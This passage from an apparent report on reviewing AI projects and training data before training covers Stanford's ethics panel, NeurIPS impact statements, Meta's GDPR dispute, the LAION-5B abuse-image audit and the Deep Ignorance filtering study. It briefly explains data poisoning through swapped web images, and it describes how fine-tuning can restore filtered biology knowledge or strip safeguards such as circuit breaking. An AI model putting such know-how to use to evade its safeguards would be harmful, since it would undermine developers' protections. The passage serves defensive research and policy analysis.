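The 58% is imprecise because only 26 people responded. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Twelve projects did not respond, and if one person from each had reported no influence, the figure would have been 15 out of 38, or 39%. The survey also left out the six large projects, even though the panel had sent all of them back. Among the respondents, four of the six whose proposals were sent back reported an influence, compared with 11 of the other 20. That difference is too small to show that the extra rounds of feedback mattered.

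Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something they had changed in response to the review, including one who changed the project's main research question. Six had barely started but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the review could have made a difference, but the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected. So even a review at the funding stage can come too late to affect the training data.

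These answers are self-reported. The founders also evaluated their own programme, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. Nobody recorded what the applicants thought about ethics beforehand. A few applicants said they had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it.

There was also no comparison group. Research teams often revise their plans between winning a grant and starting work, and some would have made the same changes without a panel. HAI could test this by randomly choosing which low-risk proposals receive the panel's comments. A year later, readers who don't know which proposals received comments could compare the designs.

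Even that experiment would measure changes in design, not harm avoided. Finding out whether Billington's revisions protected anyone would require studying how employers used the technology in real offices. The closest survey question was whether the review had made public criticism of the project less likely. Of those who answered, 73% thought it had, but less criticism benefits the researchers and may not benefit the people their work affects.

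### Five years of reviews

In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had, by its own count, spent five years reviewing more than 160 proposals, which involved over 250 researchers and $67 million. Bias was the most common risk, in 80% of projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The letter contains no new survey and no count of the projects that changed, so the first-year evaluation remains the main evidence of the review's influence.

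The letter describes one case in which a team planned a model to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the template, the researchers realised that someone could use the model to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to go further because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The organisers then began work on a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

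The review was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, requires the one-page statement, and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The Stanford Daily reports that the organisers have started to expand the review into other areas of engineering and technology, received requests to review individual projects, and run a mock review in a design course.

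The founders hoped other universities would copy the process, but the 2024 letter doesn't mention any that have. The reviewers' workload may be one obstacle. Magnus says the biggest challenge is scale, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues think staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first and halve the number professors have to read.

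The European Union, a much larger funder, has used a similar arrangement in its Horizon 2020 research programme. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes how applicants completed an ethics checklist and the programme reviewed the proposals it was considering for funding. It adds that, in one part of the programme, staff first checked whether proposals with no obvious problem needed a full screening by outside experts. The EU did not copy this process from Stanford, but its use suggests that a sift can work on a larger scale.

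### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a lighter requirement in 2020. Every paper had to include a statement about the work's broader impact, both good and bad. Researchers had usually finished training any model in the paper by the time they wrote the statement, so writing it could more easily influence their next project than the current one.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, which the conference allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The opt-out rate ranged from 25% for theory papers to 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Words meaning "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for words meaning "negative". Ashurst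 and colleagues call this a crude measure, since a sentence about helping hospitals may not contain any of the counted words.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports a closer reading of 300 statements. Bias came up in 24% of them, privacy in 19% and effects on labour in only 6%. Some authors wrote nothing about negative effects, or discussed only the consequences for their own technical field.

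A few authors took the task very seriously. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. But in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half had spent less than one hour.

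The time spent on a statement may matter less than who will read it. One Stanford researcher said a team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Every Stanford team received the panel's comments, whereas ethics experts at NeurIPS saw a paper only if a technical reviewer had flagged it. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its compulsory statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the authors have discussed possible negative effects on society.

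The two schemes differ in timing, money and the kind of researcher involved, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the panel. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which a British research funder required nanoscience researchers to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Most concentrated on relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, which suggests that asking about risks early isn't enough. Stanford's applicants often did something similar, as the 14 statements about matters for an Institutional Review Board show, but the panel could point them towards wider risks before HAI paid.

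### What a form can do without a panel

Answering a set of questions may change people's minds even if no expert reads the answers. Johnson and Heidari tested this in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, a study of 38 students in an 80-minute online class in March 2023. The students worked in teams to assess an imagined product, a realistic video-chat agent. Half the teams assessed a version that could serve almost any purpose, and half assessed one that interviewed job applicants. The three impact assessment forms came from Microsoft, a council of US government technology officials and the Canadian government. The students found the Canadian form, a scored questionnaire, hard to interpret.

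Afterwards, half the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The students' average rating of machine-learning experts' responsibility for dealing with the problems also rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.50.

The wording of the forms seems to have influenced which harms the students considered. Five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their top concerns, and no other students did. Several who used the US form worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about them. People who write assessment forms need to choose the prompts carefully, because assessors may not think of a harm that the form leaves out.

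The changes in the ratings were small, and Johnson and Heidari did not test them for statistical significance. Every group used a form, so 80 minutes of discussion alone might have had the same effect. The students answered right after the exercise, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted.

The students' complaints are at least as useful as their scores. Many said they knew too little about the product to answer, because the description left out the training data and the model's design, as an early plan often would. For students given the general-purpose version, the harms also depended on which industry adopted it. Both difficulties apply to any assessment of a large general-purpose model before training. A panel can ask for missing details, but like the students, it can't list every future use.

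### The limits of the panel's power

Stanford's panellists use scores from 1 to 5 to help choose which projects to discuss and send back, but no score blocks funding. The founders concede that they haven't yet settled how much mitigation is enough. A single threshold would make little sense for projects as different as a tutor and a chemical model, but the panel could ask each team to set its own. For example, the tutoring team might promise to stop a trial if poor students dropped out more often with the tutor than without it.

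Twenty of the 26 survey respondents agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. In the interviews, engineers were more hesitant. One feared that the panel would prevent researchers from studying important questions because of harms that might never happen. A medical researcher pointed out that an Institutional Review Board faces serious consequences if it approves too many harmful experiments, but this panel would not.

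It is also unclear who checks that teams keep their ethics commitments. In 2021 the founders were arranging for researchers to report each year on changes that affected their ethics statements. The 2026 call for proposals requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the ethics commitments.

The panel also has no authority over work that someone else funds. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection that the review threatens academic freedom by pointing out that a researcher who dislikes the review can look for money elsewhere. The panel therefore can't stop a dangerous project that finds another funder.

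All the research that the panel reviewed in its first five years cost less than developing one leading commercial AI model. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to the way they allocate staff. For a large training run, the obvious equivalent would be to withhold chips from a team until it had answered the reviewers. Companies pay for their own training, so they would have to impose this review on themselves, though in Europe they may also have to answer to a data-protection regulator.

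## Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts

In June 2024 Meta was about to train its language models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts when Ireland's data-protection regulator asked it to wait. Meta started about a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to refuse and more protection for personal details, but it still didn't ask users for consent.

### What the law requires before training

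The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people. The legal term for this is "processing", and it includes collecting posts, cleaning them and training a model on them.

Under Article 35, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Some activities always require one, including large-scale use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. National regulators publish lists of others. The assessment must contain at least:

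- a description of the processing and its purposes;
- a judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures planned against those risks.

The organisation must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" the people whose data it will use.

If the risk would still be high after mitigation, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. A regulator that thinks the plan would break the law has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also ban the processing.

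This threshold is stronger than the Stanford panel's because it applies to private companies regardless of who funds the work. But "high risk" has no numerical definition, and the organisation makes the first judgement itself. If a company decides that its safeguards have reduced the risk below that level, Article 36 doesn't require it to consult anyone.

An organisation that completes an impact assessment still needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and the dispute over Meta was largely about which one it could use. A company that relies on consent may use only the data of people who say yes. It may instead rely on "legitimate interest" and go ahead without asking, provided that its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who have a right to object.

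The difference is large because most people ignore notices. Suppose that out of 100 users, 10 would agree if asked, 10 would object and 80 would never open the message. A company would get the data of 10 people if it needed consent, but 90 if it relied on legitimate interest.

### The 2024 plan and the pause

Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in supervising it. Meta told the regulator about its plan in March 2024, according to a DPC statement (2025). Meta wanted to use public posts, comments, photos and captions from people over 18, according to Irish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and gave users until 26 June to opt out.

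The campaign group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries and asked them to stop the change before that date. According to SpaceDaily, noyb alleged that Meta also planned to use non-public data going back to 2007. Meta and the DPC both said the plan covered only public content.

By then, the DPC had read Meta's early correspondence and found what it later called "a number of issues". Meta met the regulator on 13 June and postponed the training, according to the Hamburg data-protection commissioner's press release, *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (HmbBfDI, 2024). The DPC (2024) welcomed the pause on 14 June.

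That summer the DPC also had to deal with X, which had already started training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. The regulator made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, and in August X agreed to suspend its use of the data, as the DPC (2024) announced. The agreement covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, so the regulator was trying to limit the effects of nearly three months of processing, whereas with Meta it could still ask for changes to a plan.

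### The European regulators' opinion

In September 2024 the DPC asked for a common position from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The result, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), gives general criteria and no verdict on Meta. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass three tests:

1. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
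2. The processing must be necessary. If the company could achieve its purpose just as well without personal data, or with less of it, it fails.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

The third test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted holiday photos in 2009 could hardly have expected them to be used to train a language model. The EDPB says that mentioning such a use in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. But regulators may also consider whether the person made the post public and any benefit they get from the processing.

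A company that would otherwise fail the third test can add safeguards. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, waiting between collecting the data and using it, informing people by email or through the media, and offering an opt-out that requires no reason. The GDPR's ordinary right to object is narrower, because people must give reasons related to their own situation and the company can sometimes refuse.

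The EDPB's opinion leaves out impact assessments and sensitive data, which both matter a great deal here. On sensitive data, it only cites a strict ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if an organisation collects data in bulk and can't separate sensitive items from the rest as it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies. Many Facebook posts contain sensitive data, such as details about people's health, religion or politics.

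### The 2025 plan

After the opinion, Meta revised its proposal and sent the DPC new documents. The DPC consulted the other regulators and made recommendations. In April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May. Most of the changes in this table come from the DPC's statement.

| Matter | Change between the plans |
|---|---|
| Notice | Notifications to all users in both years, a longer notice period, and instructions for making all old posts private |
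| Objection | An easier form that works inside the apps and across Europe; users had access to a form for more than a year |
| Filtering | Updated measures to remove identifying details, filter the datasets and filter the model's output |
| Risk documents | Updated impact assessment and legitimate-interest assessment |
| Posts by children | No clear change; both plans covered only adults' public posts |
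| Legal basis | No change; legitimate interest with an opt-out |

Users no longer had to justify an objection, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Several of the changes resemble the EDPB's examples, especially the unconditional opt-out and the extra notices.

The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, but it neither banned the training nor declared it lawful. Euronews (2025) reports that other regulators, in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg, had warned users about the plan in April. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, cites press reports that the Hamburg commissioner opened urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of training for at least three more months.

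A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for a court injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records the association's argument that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary and proportionate. The association also argued that Meta was breaking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.

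The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May. It found no breach of either law, and the ruling is final, according to Loschelder (2025). The ruling is a limited precedent because the court decided within 11 days, in summary proceedings, and the application concerned only data that Meta had collected from its own users. A company that copies posts from other people's websites has no such relationship with the people who wrote them.

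On 27 May the Hamburg commissioner's notice, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), told users that they could still object.

### People the opt-out does not protect

Users with public posts were the easiest group to protect, because Meta could write to them. Even so, the plan relied on each of them to read a message, understand it and act.

People in other users' posts are harder to protect because, as Goodwin notes, the opt-out form covers only what a user has published themselves. Suppose Ana objects, but her sister and two friends have posted public photos of her with her name in the captions. Meta leaves out Ana's posts but may still use the other three people's. Her father, who has never had an account, appears in the same photos and receives no notification. Removing names from the captions would help both, but a caption about "the only midwife on the island"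 would still identify someone.

Children are in a similar position. Meta planned to use only adults' posts, which excludes a 15-year-old's own public photos but not the birthday pictures that parents share. Goodwin also reports that Meta planned to use conversations with its AI services from people of any age. Teenagers' conversations might include things more private than a parent would post.

Some people reveal sensitive traits without stating them. A man who never mentions his health may post every Tuesday and Friday from the car park of a dialysis clinic. A search of the dataset for medical words would miss those posts, but a person or model that combined them could guess that he has kidney disease.

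An impact assessment should cover all these groups, since Article 35 refers to the interests of "data subjects and other persons concerned". The GDPR is well suited to examining the data, but it does less for people who are harmed by a model but have no data in it. It also wasn't designed for forecasting a model's abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

### Why the objection has to come first

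Before training, an engineer can delete posts from the dataset. Training uses the posts to adjust a model's weights, and each post may change a great many weights very slightly. Afterwards, the post is usually not stored in any single place in the model. The EDPB describes personal data as "absorbed" in the weights, from which someone may still be able to extract it.

Suppose the training data contains a trillion words and Ana wrote 50,000 of them, or 0.000005%. Leaving out her posts takes almost no work if she objects before training. Once the model has been trained on them, the surest remedy is to train it again on the other 99.999995% of the data.

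Cheaper remedies are less certain. An output filter can stop a chatbot from printing Ana's address, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about her. It offers little protection if someone obtains the weights and runs the model without the filter. Engineers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" particular information, but it's difficult to prove that nothing remains. As the EDPB points out, tests against known attacks don't show that a model would withstand other attacks.

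Iceland's official website, Ísland.is, told users to object before the end of May 2025 because their content could otherwise enter training data and be impossible to remove. Users could object later, but a late objection helps much more with future training runs than with a finished model.

If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the dataset or even the model. But the order must be proportionate, and the EDPB lets regulators consider technical and financial feasibility. The more a company has spent on a model, the stronger its argument against deletion will be. Before training, a regulator can ask the company to drop a category of data, and nothing has to be destroyed.

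Unlawful training can also create problems for other companies that use the model. The EDPB expects them to check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier violation should not affect its use. Regulators could still penalise the original training.

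### What made Meta change its plan

The regulator's intervention is the best-supported explanation for the pause. The DPC had raised concerns, and Meta postponed its plan after they met, less than two weeks before the deadline. The DPC might exaggerate its own influence, but Meta also attributed the delay to the DPC's request and said it was disappointed, according to a news report on Vulners. Nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that it had found a danger and decided to stop on its own.

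The complaints may have contributed to the pause. The complainants had asked for one shortly before it happened, and their filings made clear to the DPC that other countries' regulators would have to respond too. But the DPC had known about the plan since March, so it might have acted without the complaints. It is unclear from the public record how much difference they made.

Litigation explains much less. The consumer association sued after Meta had announced its second plan, and lost. Fear of a lawsuit could have influenced Meta earlier. The DPC showed it was willing to sue when it took X to the High Court, but that was two months after Meta had paused.

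The effect of the impact assessment is harder to isolate. The DPC lists the updated assessment among the improvements it obtained, which implies that Meta already had an earlier version. If so, writing that version had not been enough to make Meta adopt all these changes. The document probably had more effect once a regulator with the power to ban the training could read it and ask for revisions. The DPC's account doesn't mention Article 36, and the year-long delay far exceeded that article's 14 weeks, so the formal duty to consult may not be why the two sides began talking.

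LinkedIn's case fits this explanation, because an outsider again read the paperwork while the company could still act on it. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to start training on members' data in November. The regulator reviewed the company's data-protection documents, found risks and recommended changes (DPC, 2025).

This is good evidence that a review before training changed a plan, because the order of events is clear and both sides gave the same reason for the delay. However, it doesn't show how much harm the changes prevented. To estimate that, Meta could train two small models, one on the original posts and one on posts with identifying details removed, and have testers try to extract personal information from each. As with Canada's questionnaire, publishing both versions of the assessment would show what the review added.

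Brazil's regulator got a similar result with an order. On 2 July 2024, after Meta's new policy had taken effect there, the National Data Protection Authority suspended Meta's use of personal data for AI training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Its concerns included the legal basis, poor information, obstacles to objecting and the risk to children. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection process and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. Brazil's suspension lasted two months and Europe's pause nearly a year, but in both places Meta then went ahead with the training and let users opt out.

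### Proposed changes to EU law

The EU may soon write this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Member states opposed the AI clause in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but accepted a version of it on 21 October.

The new Article 88bis would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. The article is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

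Critics and supporters disagree about how much protection would remain. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. KIberblick reads the clause as keeping the balancing test, because that test is part of legitimate interest. On that reading, a company in Meta's position would still have to justify its particular plan, but opponents could no longer argue that AI training generally needs consent.

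Web scraping, the automated copying of public websites, would benefit too. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) warns that people often don't know it is happening. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft as making legitimate interest the most likely legal basis and effectively ruling out consent. That is understandable for a company that copies millions of strangers' pages and can't contact them, but Meta could contact its users and did so to tell them how to object.

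The member states' text would create a narrow exception for sensitive data. Companies could not collect such data on purpose, but some could remain in a training set by accident. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The protection would depend on how hard companies look for such data. A training set can contain billions of documents, some of them illegal or dangerous for reasons unrelated to privacy.

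## Checking and filtering training data: LAION-5B and Deep Ignorance

In a data review, a developer examines the material it plans to train a model on. The assessors of a hospital model could read a sizable share of the patient records, but nobody can read the training set of a large model. LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several well-known image generators, listed 5.85 billion pictures. At that size, reviewers rely on automated checks and samples.

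### What a data review covers

| Question | Usual check for a very large dataset | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and may the developer use it? | Record the address, date and licence of each source | Pages that copy other people's work |
| Is any of it illegal? | Compare each file with lists of known illegal images | New images, and sometimes altered copies |
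| Is any of it private? | Search for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses | People who can be recognised from context |
| Whom does it represent badly? | Count languages, regions and groups, and compare with the population | Groups that nobody thought to count |
| Has anyone tampered with it? | Compare each file with a fingerprint taken earlier | Files that were bad from the start |
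| Does it teach dangerous skills? | Keyword lists and classifiers | Unusual wording, other languages, and harmless facts that become dangerous together |

The first question is often hard to answer because AI developers don't have clear records of their training material or don't share them, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) points out. Even good records don't settle whether people agreed to the use, which was the issue in the dispute over Meta's plan.

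Reviewers look for known illegal images using hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. Both kinds let a reviewer find a known image without looking at it.

Hashes also help against data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training data to change how the model behaves. LAION-5B contains links rather than pictures, so whoever controls a website can swap the picture after the reviewers have checked it. After Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied such attacks, LAION, the organisation that made the dataset, computed hashes for the original pictures in early 2023. A developer who downloads the pictures later can reject any that no longer match. This doesn't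 help if the attacker put the poisoned picture online before LAION collected the links.

There is no list of known files for dangerous skills, so developers train classifiers, small models that score each document. Suppose 40,000 of 400 million documents teach something dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would remove 39,600 dangerous documents and about 400,000 harmless ones, and leave 400 dangerous ones in. The developer could catch more of those 400 by flagging documents with lower scores, but would also lose more harmless text.

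Some of the losses from filtering fall on particular groups. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research on cultural bias in content moderation. If a filter wrongly flags a dialect as abuse, for example, the model will learn less from the people who speak it. Reviewers should therefore check representation again after filtering.

### How LAION-5B was assembled and audited

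LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research, released LAION-5B in 2022 so that researchers outside the big companies could study models trained on billions of pictures. LAION took links and captions from Common Crawl, a public index of the web, and used the CLIP model to select pairs in which the caption fitted the picture. *LAION-5B* (2022) explains that the dataset came with scores estimating whether each item was explicit, toxic or watermarked.

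LAION had also filtered the data for illegal material. But according to 404 Media, public chats show that its leaders already knew images of child sexual abuse might be in their datasets. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators.

Larger datasets are harder to check, and they may also contain a higher proportion of bad material. *Into the LAION's Den*, a 2023 audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, found a higher rate of hateful captions in a LAION dataset of two billion image-caption pairs than in an earlier one of 400 million.

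The audit that led LAION to withdraw the dataset began after someone in the field noticed worrying keywords in the image descriptions and told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who started work in September 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined both kinds of hash with classifiers and searches for similar images. The researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where it could.

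The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, a number the team called "a significant undercount". Gizmodo's figure of 3,226 counts suspected cases.

Random sampling would probably have missed the problem. The 1,008 images amount to one in every 5.8 million entries, so a random sample of a million entries would have only a 16% chance of including any of them. A reviewer would need to check about 17 million entries for a 95% chance.

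### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION could have removed the links sooner if Stanford had warned it first.

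LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

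LAION then used its explicit-content scores to remove many more entries. One version leaves out about 65 million that had both a very high score and suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million to exclude most explicit material of any kind.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable only for images that the organisations already knew about. A list of known images can't rule out others, and Thiel had found many new candidates, which outside parties then verified. Because LAION compared exact hashes, it could also have missed a resized copy of a known image unless that copy's own hash was on a list. LAION concluded that current filters alone can't guarantee protection, and it advised anyone who builds a dataset from the web to obtain such hash lists.

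Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Stanford recommended that people stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that in 2024 the company Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This prevented new downloads from that page but did not affect copies people already had. The original dataset was also hard to recall. After the cleaned version came out, a Hugging Face employee, yjernite, asked a user in *Legal issue(s)* to update or remove what appeared to be an old copy.

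The audit clearly changed the dataset, since LAION withdrew it at once and disclosed what it removed. The evidence that it changed any model is weaker. Runway withdrew its model about eight months after the report, for reasons that are unclear. The same hash checks would have been much more useful before anyone trained on the data.

Outsiders could do this audit only because LAION had published its data. The Stanford team scanned no other dataset for the report, so its findings don't show that LAION's dataset was worse than large companies' private ones. A company that keeps its training data secret has to find such material itself or give an auditor access.

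### Deep Ignorance: training a model without dangerous biology

Developers should remove illegal images regardless of the effect on the model. Scientific text is harder to judge, because a paper that helps one reader develop a vaccine may help another plan an attack. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied whether a model trained without such papers would still lack the knowledge in them after its weights became public.

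Deep Ignorance trained several models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text, some on the full dataset and some on filtered versions. Any large difference in their knowledge was therefore probably due to the filtering. Canada's questionnaire, Stanford's review and Meta's plan include no such comparison.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the text came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion tokens had a higher proportion of scientific papers and worked questions.

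The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology and checked them, which left a list of 6,178. A program then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.
2. A smaller language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each document that the keyword list had flagged. The researchers discarded any with a score above a set threshold.

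The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the second stage in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Even applying both stages to all the text would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

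The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Random guessing gives a score of 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
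| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The second row is probably the better measure of knowledge. Multiple-choice questions often give away the answer, and someone who always chose the longest option would score 46% on the original version of this test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, but some clues may remain. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they could not compare the options.

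### What the filter withstood

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers can apply after training.

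Filtering also remained effective when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on sensitive biology did not rise. The same fine-tuning soon disabled circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

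Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about a text they had never seen. Circuit breaking offered some protection here, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

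This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues also say that a person could use the same search tool to find whatever the model finds, so the model may not help much. It may help more if the person can find a paper but needs help to understand it.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier study that had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour influenced it more easily. A model needs particular facts to answer a virology question, but it can produce rude text without much abuse in its training data. Bengio and colleagues also find that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

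### The useful text that went with it

The general test scores suggest that filtering did very little harm to the models, but the tests don't cover everything the models failed to learn. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of what the weak filter removed. The samples include an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics, a summary of research on lung-transplant rejection, and an answer about analysing proteins in prostate cancer. The filter also removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software.

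The researchers deliberately set the filter to remove too much rather than too little. With a more lenient setting throughout, the two-stage filter removed 0.9% of the web documents instead of 8.4%. Of the documents the keyword list flagged, the classifier therefore scored only about one in nine as more likely than not to be about sensitive biology.

A developer who wants a model to help doctors should test it separately on medicine, since an average score that includes history, law and common sense could hide a loss there. The developer should also have specialists read a sample of the rejected documents, which takes a few days, so that they can correct the filter before training.

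*Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods, warns that the same filters can also remove historical events or viewpoints that a government dislikes. Other developers may then train on the already filtered public data without knowing what is missing. An assessment should state what the filter is meant to remove and who chose the categories, even if the developer has to keep the exact keywords secret.

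### Filtering by AI companies

By 2025, several large developers had said that they filter harmful text out of their pretraining data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it judged the results.

That month, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the text lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

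Deep Ignorance compared six ways to identify harmful text. A large model following written instructions was the most accurate on the test documents, which other models had written. But using it as a second check on real training data produced a model that scored slightly higher on the test of dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filter. The paper suggests that the test documents may have differed too much from real web pages. Developers therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on artificial examples. They need to train small models on the filtered data and test what those models know.

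Chen and colleagues also found that stricter filtering mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. They could choose how much of this loss to accept. They don't say whether Anthropic used the filter for a released model.

In late 2026, not every developer was yet filtering training data for dangerous skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers removed duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal details before pretraining. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise and repeat a passage. The report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

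### Later experiments

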